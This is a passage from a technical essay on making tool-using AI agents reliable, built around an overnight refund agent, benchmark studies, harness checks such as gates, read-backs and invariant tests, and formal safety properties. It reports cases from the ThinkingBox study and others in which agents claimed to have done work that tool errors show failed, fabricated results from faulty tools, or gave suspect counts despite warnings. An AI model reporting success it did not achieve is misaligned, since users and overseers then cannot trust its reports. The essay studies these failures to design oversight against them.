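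The value of c is therefore probably much higher for loud errors than for silent ones. Recovery can also come too late, since an agent can return to the right web page but can't take back an email it has sent.

### How an error spreads through the history

An agent can base all its later steps on one wrong result. Suppose the refund agent's first lookup returns only 100 of the day's 300 charges, with no sign that the list is incomplete. Even if every later call is correct, the agent will miss the customers whose second charge isn't on the list. It may then report that it has refunded all the duplicates.

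Errors also spread by imitation, as when Kimi K2 copied faulty call identifiers from its history. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first.

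The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored each answer against the previous total, so an inherited mistake did not count as a new one. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. The largest models were almost perfect after a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

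Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. They were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were right or wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Such imitation is therefore probably weaker in today's leading agents, most of which reason before they act. Reasoning helps less when an agent starts from a false premise. In the addition task, the model can work out the total again because the correct words and numbers are still in its input, but the refund agent cannot reconstruct 200 charges it never received.

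Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect. The estimates are rough because they come from searching for descriptions of repeated mistakes, which can have other causes.

A failed call can make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the history. Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect.

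Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed call made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model received the same input as before and always chose the most likely token. A harness that removes a malformed call should therefore replace it with a note about the fault.

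Gumaan's models are far smaller than the ones most agents use, and larger models may make better use of error messages. But retries by programming agents don't seem to be independent either. An analysis by Yang, cited by Gumaan, estimates that errors are 7.1 times as likely when a failed attempt is still in the history.

Shortening the history has mixed effects. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns, but their task required only the latest total. *DeLoop* (2026) studied loops, in which an agent repeats an action and gets the same result as before. When the harness summarised the history, the share of tasks with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B, although training the model on its own loops cut this to 6.1%. A summary may omit what the agent has already tried or, in the case of the refund agent, which customers it has already paid.

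### Whether failing agents drift off course

The same model often succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, argues that many of these failures are drift from a path that the model is able to follow. Lee used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that more than half of successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Each run then received a score:

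```
adherence = tools in both the run and the usual path
            / tools in either
```

When a model had both successes and failures on the same task, the successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average. The gap was not statistically detectable in the first half of the run and became clear only near the end. After a call to a tool outside the usual set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, which more than doubled the baseline rate of 18.1%.

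This pattern fits the idea that small deviations build on one another, and it is evidence against the idea that a single wrong choice of tool early in the run explains the failure. But the score ignores the arguments in each call, so it still counts an agent as on the path if it refunds 40 cents instead of $40. An agent may also turn to unusual tools because the task is already going badly, in which case the failure would be causing the drift. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could affect both drift and failure.

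Drift also can't explain most failures on this benchmark. Only 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed results across three runs, while 65% failed all three. By Lee's counts, the mixed pairs account for about 15% of all failed runs.

Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this from past runs and did not test it. Restarting the refund agent without idempotency keys could also pay the same customers again.

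### What agents do when tools misbehave

Recovery depends on recognising what has gone wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault:

- The tool no longer matched its documentation.
- The call lost or changed arguments on its way to the tool.
- The tool timed out or crashed.
- The result came back in an unexpected format.
- Different sources gave incomplete or conflicting answers.

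Every task was still solvable, for example by trying again or using another tool. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. On average, the models solved 58% of the tasks with oddly formatted results but only 26% of those in which the call lost or changed arguments. A model can see an odd format in the result, but a tool that receives altered arguments may return a plausible answer to a different request.

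In 48.6% of failed runs, the agent kept calling tools after an error without recovering, and in another 26.7% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. The researchers used medians to define heavy tool use, so the exact shares depend partly on that choice.

After the first failed call, models retried the same tool 44% to 76% of the time, but the models that retried most did not perform consistently better or worse. A further test on 200 tasks suggests that the main difficulty was diagnosing the fault. Five models scored 35 to 50 percentage points higher when the tools worked. Giving a model ten more rounds after it failed recovered 3.5 to 11.5 points, while briefly explaining the fault recovered 25.5 to 35.5.

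In both cases, the test harness detected that the agent had failed. An unattended agent that makes a silent error gets neither an explanation nor a prompt to try again.

### Runs that look finished but left the wrong state

ThinkingBox-Bench, a Microsoft benchmark, checks what an agent changed. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools that read and alter records. When it finishes, software compares the records with the correct final state, so the agent can take any route but fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 tasks, another model also checks the agent's final message.

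Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* covers the first 12 models, whose success rates ranged from 4.7% to 65.4%. Li and colleagues, in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, extended the results to 18 models, again with 20 attempts at every task. The table gives six of them:

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks failed all 20 times |
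|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.7% | 0 | 378 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 succeeded about equally often, but Kimi K3 passed some attempts and failed others on 408 tasks, compared with only 129 for GPT-6 Astra. An operator could find most of the jobs that GPT-6 Astra always gets wrong with a modest number of tests, then assign them to a person. With Kimi K3, almost any job might fail on a given night. Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, whose wording also changes between attempts.

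Li and colleagues analysed 121,680 runs by 12 models and found that most of the 79,853 failed runs looked complete. In 67% of the failures, the agent had called a tool that changes records, received no explicit error from its last tool call, and ended the conversation normally. These failures made up 44% of all runs. That share would be lower for the best models, since Claude Opus 5 failed only about a third of its runs.

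The failures also vary in seriousness. In one, the agent accurately answered a customer's question about a missing parcel but failed because it didn't put the support ticket on hold, as the shop's rules required. In another, the agent gave an insurance customer a third payment extension in one year, when the maximum was two.

Some agents report that work succeeded when they know it failed, or at least have evidence of the failure in their history. In one run, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission first. Instead, it told the employee that it had updated the access, although nothing had changed. Microsoft describes a similar case in which an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added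 a request for a quiet room, although the field in the booking is still empty.

On average, about 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. Many runs still ended without an error, which is possible because the problem can occur mid-run and later calls can succeed, so a harness that inspects only the last result would miss it. The researchers gave each run one label and checked for this category first, so the 80% does not measure how often calls were badly written.

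Agents seem more likely to report a failure honestly when it is obvious. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small test in which agents had to log in to a website. When the author cleared the cookies and reloaded the page halfway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. When the failure was subtle, the agents never reported it. One simple task is weak evidence about agents in general, but it suggests that an agent's final message is least useful for failures that nothing else reveals.

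### Which errors matter more in a longer run

An error becomes more serious in a long run if later steps depend on it. Suppose 0.2% of calls go wrong silently. If each error affects only one customer, a run of 500 calls has one error on average, five times as many as a run of 100. If every call after the first error is also wrong, the expected number of bad calls rises from about 9 in a run of 100 to 184 in a run of 500, or roughly 20 times as many.

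| Error | Effect of a longer run |
|---|---|
| A rejected call that the agent corrects at once | A few more wasted steps |
| A wrong reason on one refund | More such errors, in proportion to the number of refunds |
| An incomplete list that later steps rely on | More damage, because more steps depend on the list |
| Every refund sent as 40 cents | More customers affected, though one test refund would expose the mistake |
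| A forgotten final email | Probably more likely as the history grows |
| A missing permission that blocks every call | Little difference, because the first call already fails |

The benchmarks only partly support the idea that longer tasks are more fragile. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved 57.7% of tasks with up to three tools and 46.2% of those with five or more. Most other models also did worse with more tools, although the tasks differed in other ways. Lee found that leaving the usual path was less strongly associated with failure on longer tasks, perhaps because the agent had more chances to recover.

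Clustered errors also change what an operator should expect. Suppose 2% of calls go wrong silently on one night in ten and none do on the others. The average is still 0.2%, but 90% of nights are free of silent errors instead of 37%, and a bad night has ten errors on average. A week of good results would therefore be weak evidence that the next night is safe.

The shop can limit how far an error spreads by starting a new run for each customer, with only that customer's records in the history. A malformed call or wrong assumption in one case then can't affect the next. This wouldn't help if the original list of charges was incomplete.

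## Checks that run outside the model

Starting a new run for each customer limits how far an error spreads, but it doesn't reveal the error. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a production system in which people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures. Nobody is reading the refund agent's output at two in the morning, so the harness has to do the checking. It can check a call before the call runs, check the result when it arrives, and monitor the run as a whole. The model can't skip these checks, because the harness runs them whatever the model writes.

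### Policy gates before a call

A policy gate is code that compares a proposed call with a written rule and the current records. The refund agent's gate might look like this:

```
allow create_refund(charge, amount) only if
    another charge exists for the same order
    and no dispute is open on either charge
    and amount equals the full charge
```

This gate would stop the 40-cent refund and the refund to a customer with an open dispute, both of which pass a schema check. It does not help a customer whose refund the agent never requests. Like a state machine, it depends on its own lookups to be correct.

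Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's rules forbid. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left wrong records without any tool error. Four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, although that test had only five attempts per task and was not repeated.

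Gates need no extra model calls, but somebody has to write them correctly. In an audit of five candidate gates, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them rightly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, only two of them rightly. The cancellation gate was also the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

A correct gate can still leave the task unfinished. On one airline task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Gates also add little where a tool already enforces the rule. On eight such retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a faulty gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

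If one of these gates crashes, the harness lets the call through, or "fails open". That suits a benchmark, where a bug in a gate would otherwise spoil the results. A gate on refunds should fail closed, meaning the harness stops the action whenever the check fails or can't run. The worst result is then a late refund, which the shop can pay in the morning.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to every tool. The harness keeps a record of verified facts, separate from the conversation, and allows a call only if those facts satisfy the tool's precondition. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real Model Context Protocol servers, preconditions blocked 17.6% of attempted calls. Nearly half of the blocked calls contained invented values, such as file identifiers that no tool had returned.

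### Review by a second model

Some rules are hard to write as code, such as whether an email answers the customer's complaint. For these, a second model can review the proposed call and send it back with comments. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o as the agent and allowed up to five rounds of review. In one example, the reviewer stopped a flight booking because the agent hadn't checked for available seats.

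A reviewer also makes mistakes. When o3-mini was the reviewer, it corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors but spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses. At those rates, a reviewer corrects more responses than it spoils only if the agent is wrong more than about 24% of the time. On requests that needed a tool, the agent was wrong only about 9% of the time, yet the reviewer raised accuracy from 90.9% to 91.8%, so the two sets of figures probably don't cover the same cases.

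On τ²-bench, review raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. All the gain came from the telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while the airline and retail tasks got slightly worse. Review also lengthened the average conversation from 159 seconds to 384. An overnight job can probably tolerate the delay, but the calls that the reviewer spoils are a bigger problem, since nobody is there to overrule it.

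A reviewer that acts before the call can't check what the tool returns. When Dip and colleagues gave agents a service that silently returned wrong counts, 73.8% of the answers were wrong with a reviewer and 74.0% without one.

### Postconditions and read-backs

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently making something up. These failures began when the agent accepted bad data the first time it saw it, before any retry, so a check on the result has to run before the model reads it.

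A postcondition is a rule that the result must satisfy. In ToolGate, a result that breaks its postcondition never enters the record of verified facts, and the harness tries another tool. Postconditions rejected 11.8% of attempted calls on MCP-Universe, and more than half of those rejections were for empty results. They also mattered more than preconditions. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on three groups of tasks was as follows:

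| Version of ToolGate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of check | 57.0% |
| Postconditions only | 52.5% |
| Preconditions only | 46.2% |
| Neither | 37.6% |

A contract can be too strict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks about the weather in New York, and the first service returns the temperature and "sunny". The postcondition also requires the humidity, which the user didn't ask for, so the harness discards the answer and makes an extra call to a second service.

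The same policy would be dangerous for the refund agent. Rejecting empty results would hold up every customer who has no disputes, because an empty list is the correct answer for them. Trying another tool after a payment could be worse, because the first refund has already gone out by the time the postcondition fails, and a second tool would pay the customer again.

After an action, the harness can instead read the record back from the service. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues have this check return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" covers services where a change takes time to appear. The check also has to compare every important field, because a record may exist and still be incomplete. For the refund agent, the check would look for a refund of 4000 cents on `ch_102` with the status `succeeded`. It would expose the refund that the agent's morning summary lists as paid but whose status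 is still `requires_action`.

The expected values have to come from a source other than the call. If the call mistakenly requested a 40-cent refund and the harness checked for that amount, the read-back would pass. The harness should take the amount from the duplicate charge. Each read-back requires one more request, and somebody has to write a separate read-back for each kind of action.

### Warnings learned from past results

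Writing a contract for every tool takes time, so Panthi and Abdelfattah generate theirs from earlier runs that went well. Their software, Outcome Monitors, looks for patterns that held in all of those runs, such as a positive price, a status from a short list, or a total equal to the sum of its parts. When a new result breaks a pattern, the harness passes the result to the agent with a warning that names the broken pattern and lists other tools that could do the same step. The agent may ignore the warning.

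The researchers tested this on 80 tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark whose tools sometimes return bad data in the right format. Across four models, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, a warning without the list of tools worked no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. Knowing what to try next apparently helped the agents more than being told what was wrong.

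The warnings added 7% to the cost of the model, while a version of the reviewer from Ta and colleagues added 498% and helped less. On tasks without faults, the warnings caused five runs to succeed and five to fail.

Learned patterns can only catch faults that look abnormal. The researchers also wrote faults based on real production incidents, without reference to those patterns, and the software's detection rate fell to about 46% on these. It caught 83% of the faults that showed up in structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text. The agents completed no more tasks than before.

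### How SilentGuard tests a count

A count of 120 can be wrong without looking abnormal, so no inspection of the response alone will expose it. SilentGuard, the harness built by Dip and colleagues, sends further queries to the same service and checks whether the answers agree. It relies on invariants, which are relations that must hold whenever a tool has worked correctly. For a search with two conditions, A and B, the invariant is:

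```
count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)
```

Suppose a catalogue has 400 records, 120 of which meet condition A. Of those 120, 45 also meet condition B. The agent asks how many records meet both conditions, but the service silently ignores B:

| Query | Working service | Service that ignores B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45 | 120 |
| A and not B | 75 | 120 |
| A | 120 | 120 |
| Sum of the first two | 120 | 240 |

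The agent receives only the 120 in the first row, which gives no sign of an error. The harness sends the other two queries itself and detects that the results are inconsistent, because 120 + 120 does not equal 120.

It repeats the test for every condition, because testing only A would miss this fault. A search for B alone would return all 400 records and a search for "B and not A" would return 280, so the counts would add up (120 + 280 = 400). The full test takes two extra queries per condition, or six for a search with three conditions.

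SilentGuard also has exact checks for other kinds of call. If the tool returns a list, every record must meet the filter, no record may appear twice, and the length must match the reported total. If the service publishes its parameters, the harness rejects any call that uses an unlisted parameter. It can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes, since an ignored filter gives the same count for any value. Where no exact check exists, SilentGuard uses learned patterns like those in Outcome Monitors.

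### Releasing, warning and withholding

If a result fails a check, the harness sends the same call again and releases the new result if it passes. If the new result also fails, the harness estimates how likely the check is to raise a false alarm. The estimate is 1/(n + 2) for a learned pattern that held in n good examples, and zero for an exact check.

```
all checks pass                          -> release the result
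a failed check has a rate of 1% or less  -> withhold it
any other failed check                   -> release it with a warning
```

A learned pattern needs at least 98 good examples to justify withholding a result. In the experiments, no pattern had more than 52, so SilentGuard withheld only results that failed an exact check and attached warnings to the rest.

When the harness withholds a count, it deletes the number from the response and tells the agent not to guess. The agent can try a different search, but the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check. That count must also come from a search with at least as many conditions as any other in the run, so the agent can't answer with the result of a looser search. After rejecting two answers, the harness itself reports that it can't determine the count.

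### Silent faults in 15 public services

Dip and colleagues sent deliberately flawed requests to 15 public research APIs to find out whether such faults occur outside a laboratory. Eleven failed silently in at least one way. Ten ignored misnamed filters, and three dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 that the researchers could test for this returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error.

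When a filter was misnamed, the chemistry database ChEMBL reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Changing a filter's value exposed 26 of 28 ignored filters. For filters with typos in their values, that check and the count test together caught all 15 cases and raised no false alarms on the correct spellings. The survey doesn't measure how often agents make such requests.

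### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues then tested agents on a catalogue of 400 invented records, with 36 questions about how many records met two or three conditions. The service had one of six silent faults, such as ignoring a condition or treating "and" as "or". Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without a check and in 1.7% with SilentGuard. Their accuracy on questions without faults stayed at 84.9%.

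Part of the experiment separated the evidence of a fault from the power to act on it. A second model judged each result, either with or without the answers to the harness's extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or a reason for the harness to block the result. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

| What the judge saw | Verdict as advice | Harness blocked the result |
|---|---|---|
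| The question and the response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The extra queries as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking and evidence each achieved almost nothing alone. Without evidence, the judge couldn't tell a wrong count from a right one. With evidence but no blocking, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with faults, but the agent still reported the suspect number in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

The agents had registered the problem. In a test with an earlier form of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still gave a number, perhaps because the question asked for one. A short instruction that allowed them to say that they couldn't determine the count made a large difference, but only for some models:

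| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Permission alone changed little, since an agent with no sign of a fault has no reason to use it. Combined with the warning, it left between 0% and 59% of answers wrong, depending on the open model. An operator who relied on the combination would have to retest it after every model change. Enforcement by the harness cut the average share of wrong answers for the three GPT-5.6 models from 70.2% to 0.5%.

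Asking a model to run the test itself was a poor substitute for running it outside the model. When asked to do this, the GPT-5.6 models gave few wrong answers (4.5%), but their accuracy on questions without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most of them.

Deleting the suspect number also mattered. In another version, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible. The open models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of runs, and the GPT-5.6 models in 33.9%. About half of the open models' wrong answers came from agents that kept searching until another query passed the test.

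### What SilentGuard gives up

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. In 95.8% of the runs with faults, the open models reported that they couldn't determine the count. Their rate of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the harness also withheld some correct counts.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the service fails. If a quarter of the questions run into a silent fault, SilentGuard answers 67% of them, and 3.3% of its answers are wrong. Without a check, the agents answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers are wrong. For every 100 questions, SilentGuard produces about four fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones.

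The researchers also tried repairing the count by calculating it another way. This produced the correct count in 57.3% of runs with the faults they had designed it for. In 216 tasks with six new kinds of fault, it released 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified. An unattended agent could not tell those 49 from correct counts.

With the new faults, SilentGuard also still released 53 wrong counts in the same 216 tasks, or 24.5%, compared with 61.1% without a check. All 53 came from faults that keep the invariant true. Suppose the refund agent searches for order 104 and the payment service also returns charges for order 1042. Every charge still falls either inside or outside the search, so the counts add up, but the agent could mistake two customers' charges for one customer being charged twice.

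A false zero can pass the count test for the same reason. If the agent searches for `open` disputes instead of `needs_response`, the zero plus the number that are "not open" still equals the correct total. The test therefore doesn't replace a closed list of permitted values.

The test can also give a wrong result if the data changes while it runs. In one experiment on a live service, four wrong answers passed the value-change check because the total happened to change between two queries. Missing values can also break the invariant, since a blank entry may count as neither meeting nor failing a condition.

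On nine real services with slightly wrong documentation, SilentGuard reduced the open models' wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. Rejecting unlisted parameters did just as well on its own (21.0%), so an operator with limited time should probably start with that check. Most of the remaining errors involved services that accept filters inside a single line of search text, where a parameter check can't detect them.

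The extra queries roughly doubled the time for a run with a fault, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the number of tokens. The judge took 47.2 seconds.

### Why the studies rank these checks differently

Outcome Monitors more than doubled the completion rate in its own study, but left 72.2% of answers wrong in the tests by Dip and colleagues. These findings are compatible because the learned patterns could often flag the results of the faults injected in the first study as abnormal, and the agent usually had another tool to try. In the second study, a wrong count looked as normal as a right one, and the patterns raised an alarm in only 3.5% of the runs with faults.

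Dip and colleagues also ran several methods on ToolMaze, where the count test doesn't apply. SilentGuard completed 36.0% of the tasks with silent faults and Outcome Monitors 30.5%. A method that sent every call twice and used a checklist and learned warnings did better, completing 43.7%, because half of the faults disappeared after the first call. But it repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, so it is unsuitable for the refund agent.

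The check should therefore depend on the tool. An exact check is best for a search that supports one, and learned patterns cover tools with no known invariant. Neither kind of check can undo an action, so a tool that moves money needs a gate that can block the call and a read-back afterward to confirm the result.

### Checks over the whole run

Every call in a run can pass its own checks even though the agent skipped half the customers. To catch that, the harness has to look at the run as a whole:

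| Check | What it sees | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop limit | The same call with the same result several times | A loop in which the arguments keep changing | May stop an agent that is waiting for a slow payment |
| Reference trace | A dispute check that is absent or comes too late | A wrong amount, if it compares only tool names | Somebody has to update it when the job changes |
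| Budget | Far too many calls or too much money | Many small errors below the limit | May stop a busy but correct night |
| Missing-progress alarm | A run that crashed, stalled or ended early | Steady progress on the wrong work | Needs a reliable count of the work to be done |

A budget needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Suppose an agent should refund $40 to each of 125 customers, or $5,000 in total. If it sends each customer 40 cents instead, it pays out only $50, which wouldn't trigger a spending cap. Comparing the total paid with the expected total would expose the mistake.

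The missing-progress alarm has to run outside the agent's process, because a crashed process can't report its own crash. For example, a separate program could compare the list of customers with the confirmed refunds and held cases at three o'clock. It would find the customer whose refund call the parser lost, provided the list of customers didn't come from the agent.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a similar split between omissions and false results. A check for unfinished work caught all seven runs that had stopped early without an error, but monitors for unusual behaviour caught only one of three fabrications. When Dubey restarted failing runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, 45% recovered, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. Restarting this way suits research tasks, but the refund agent's harness would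 have to keep its record of payments.

Very simple monitors can look useful until the harness improves. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested one that stops the run at the second tool error or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor took a few millionths of a second per run. Once the model could see the parameter schemas, malformed calls largely disappeared, and the monitor did worse than stopping runs at random.

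Monitors that judge a whole run also raise too many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of failed runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If one run in 100 fails, only about one alarm in 12 is real. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) therefore recommends using such monitors to decide which runs a person should review first. The paper also found that failed runs tend to be longer, so a monitor can score well by measuring little more than length.

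### Where the agent should stop

A failed check protects the customer only if it changes what happens next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead, from an effective gate, which blocks the action it rejects. If the refund tool remains available after a failed dispute check, the agent may still call it.

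Stopping the program at once isn't necessarily safe, since a refund may already be on its way. The harness should first block new refunds, then look up the outcome of any request that it has sent. After that, each customer should be in one of three states:

- **Not sent:** no refund has left the harness, so the case can wait.
- **Confirmed:** the payment service has recorded the refund, and nobody should send it again.
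- **Uncertain:** the harness sent a request but can't establish what happened, so only a retry with the same idempotency key is safe.

If a failed check concerns a single order, the harness can hold that customer's refund and continue with the others. If the list of charges fails a check, or the same check fails for several customers in a row, the fault probably affects every customer, and the harness should stop all refunds.

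The agent should also have a limited number of attempts to get past a failed check. Otherwise it may repeat a forbidden call all night, or keep changing a search until one version passes.

### The queue and the log

Held cases need to reach a person who can decide them. A message such as "refund failed" would force that person to reconstruct the run, so the harness should put the evidence in the queue:

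```json
{
  "state": "not_sent",
  "proposed": {"charge": "ch_102", "amount": 4000},
  "failed_check": "dispute_count",
  "counts": {
    "customer_and_open": 1,
    "customer_and_not_open": 1,
    "customer": 1
  },
  "already_ran": ["list_charges", "check_order"],
  "refund_request_sent": false
}
```

An employee can see from the three counts that the service ignored the dispute's status, and can then look up the dispute by hand. If the employee approves the refund at nine o'clock, the harness should repeat its checks before sending it, because the customer may have opened a new dispute since two.

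False alarms determine how much work the queue creates. In their audit on ToolMaze, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that learned patterns wrongly flagged 1.39% of normal results. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a night would raise about seven false alarms. One employee could review seven, but a company with 50 such agents would face about 350 every morning, and people might start approving them without looking. The queue should also alert someone when cases go unopened.

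The log has to record what ran, which may differ from what the agent reported. For each call, it should contain the request, the idempotency key, the service's full response, the result of each check and the harness's decision. As with a checkpoint, the harness should log the request before sending it. If the harness withholds a result from the model, it should still keep the original for investigators.

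In Jarmak's design, work counts as complete only when there is independent evidence that it is finished, not just the agent's report. The refund log should therefore mark a case as complete only after a read-back. The agent should not have permission to change the log, since a faulty run could otherwise alter the record of its own mistakes.

The shop can test all of this before the agent's first unattended night. An engineer can make the dispute search ignore its status filter on a test copy of the payment service, then run the agent on a customer with a known dispute. The test passes only if no money moves, the case appears in the queue, and the log lists every call that ran.

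## Whether format reliability is a safety property

Format reliability is the share of attempted calls that parse and match the schema. It is not obvious whether this is a matter of safety or only of convenience, because a harness that blocks bad calls, reads results back and fails closed can prevent many wrong payments no matter how badly the model writes its calls. The answer depends partly on what "safety" means. "Safety property" has an exact meaning in the mathematics of programs, engineers who build dangerous machinery use "safety" more broadly, and researchers in AI alignment mainly ask what a system is trying to do.

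### Safety in formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguished two kinds of requirement. A safety property rules out some bad event, while a liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens. They treat a run as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever, and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it:

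```
P is a safety property if
    every run outside P has a finite beginning
    that no continuation can bring back into P

P is a liveness property if
    every finite beginning has some continuation
    that puts the whole run in P
```

A violation of a safety property occurs at an identifiable point in a finite trace, and nothing later can undo it. "No malformed call runs" is a safety property, because the violation occurs as soon as a tool starts work on a malformed call. "The agent eventually refunds every duplicate charge" is a liveness property, because the agent could always issue a missing refund later.

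Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be all runs except those in C but not in P. The runs in both C and L are then exactly the runs in P, and the rest of the proof shows that L is a liveness property. The refund agent's job, to refund every duplicate charge and nothing else, divides into a safety property, never making a wrong refund, and a liveness property, eventually refunding each duplicate charge.

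The distinction limits what a harness can do. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program and halts it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties, since it has no information about future steps. In one example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop.

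| Requirement | Type | Can a harness enforce it by halting the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| No malformed call runs | Safety | Yes |
| No refund runs before a dispute check | Safety | Yes |
| The agent eventually refunds every duplicate charge | Liveness | No |
| The agent refunds every duplicate charge by 6 a.m. | Safety | No, because halting the agent does not stop the clock |
| At least 99% of the run's calls are well formed | Liveness | No |
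| The agent acts the same way in every run | Neither | No |

The requirement that 99% of calls be well formed is a liveness property because an agent can always make up for a malformed call by writing enough good ones later. So format reliability, as researchers measure it, is not a safety property in the formal sense. The rule that no malformed call runs is a safety property, but it describes the harness rather than the model. It can hold even if the model garbles half its calls, as long as the harness rejects every malformed one.

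Run-to-run consistency doesn't fit either definition, because nobody can judge it from a single run. Schneider makes the same point about leaks of secret information. Whether one value reveals another depends on how the two vary across many possible runs.

Even an enforceable rule needs a monitor that observes every relevant step and that the program can't alter. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one. If the refund agent also had a command line and the payment company's password, it could pay a customer without using `create_refund`, and a check on that tool would never run.

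An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule of this kind. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker therefore also require a good monitor to leave acceptable runs unchanged. They prove that a monitor that can insert and suppress actions, instead of only halting the program, can also enforce some liveness properties. For example, the harness could send the customer's email itself after each refund. But the harness has to know which action is missing and be able to carry it out, and if it could do this for every duplicate charge, the agent would be almost unnecessary.

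### Safety in engineering and alignment

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that components can together cause an accident without any of them failing. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a probe that NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the sensors in its legs had probably produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the probe was still descending.

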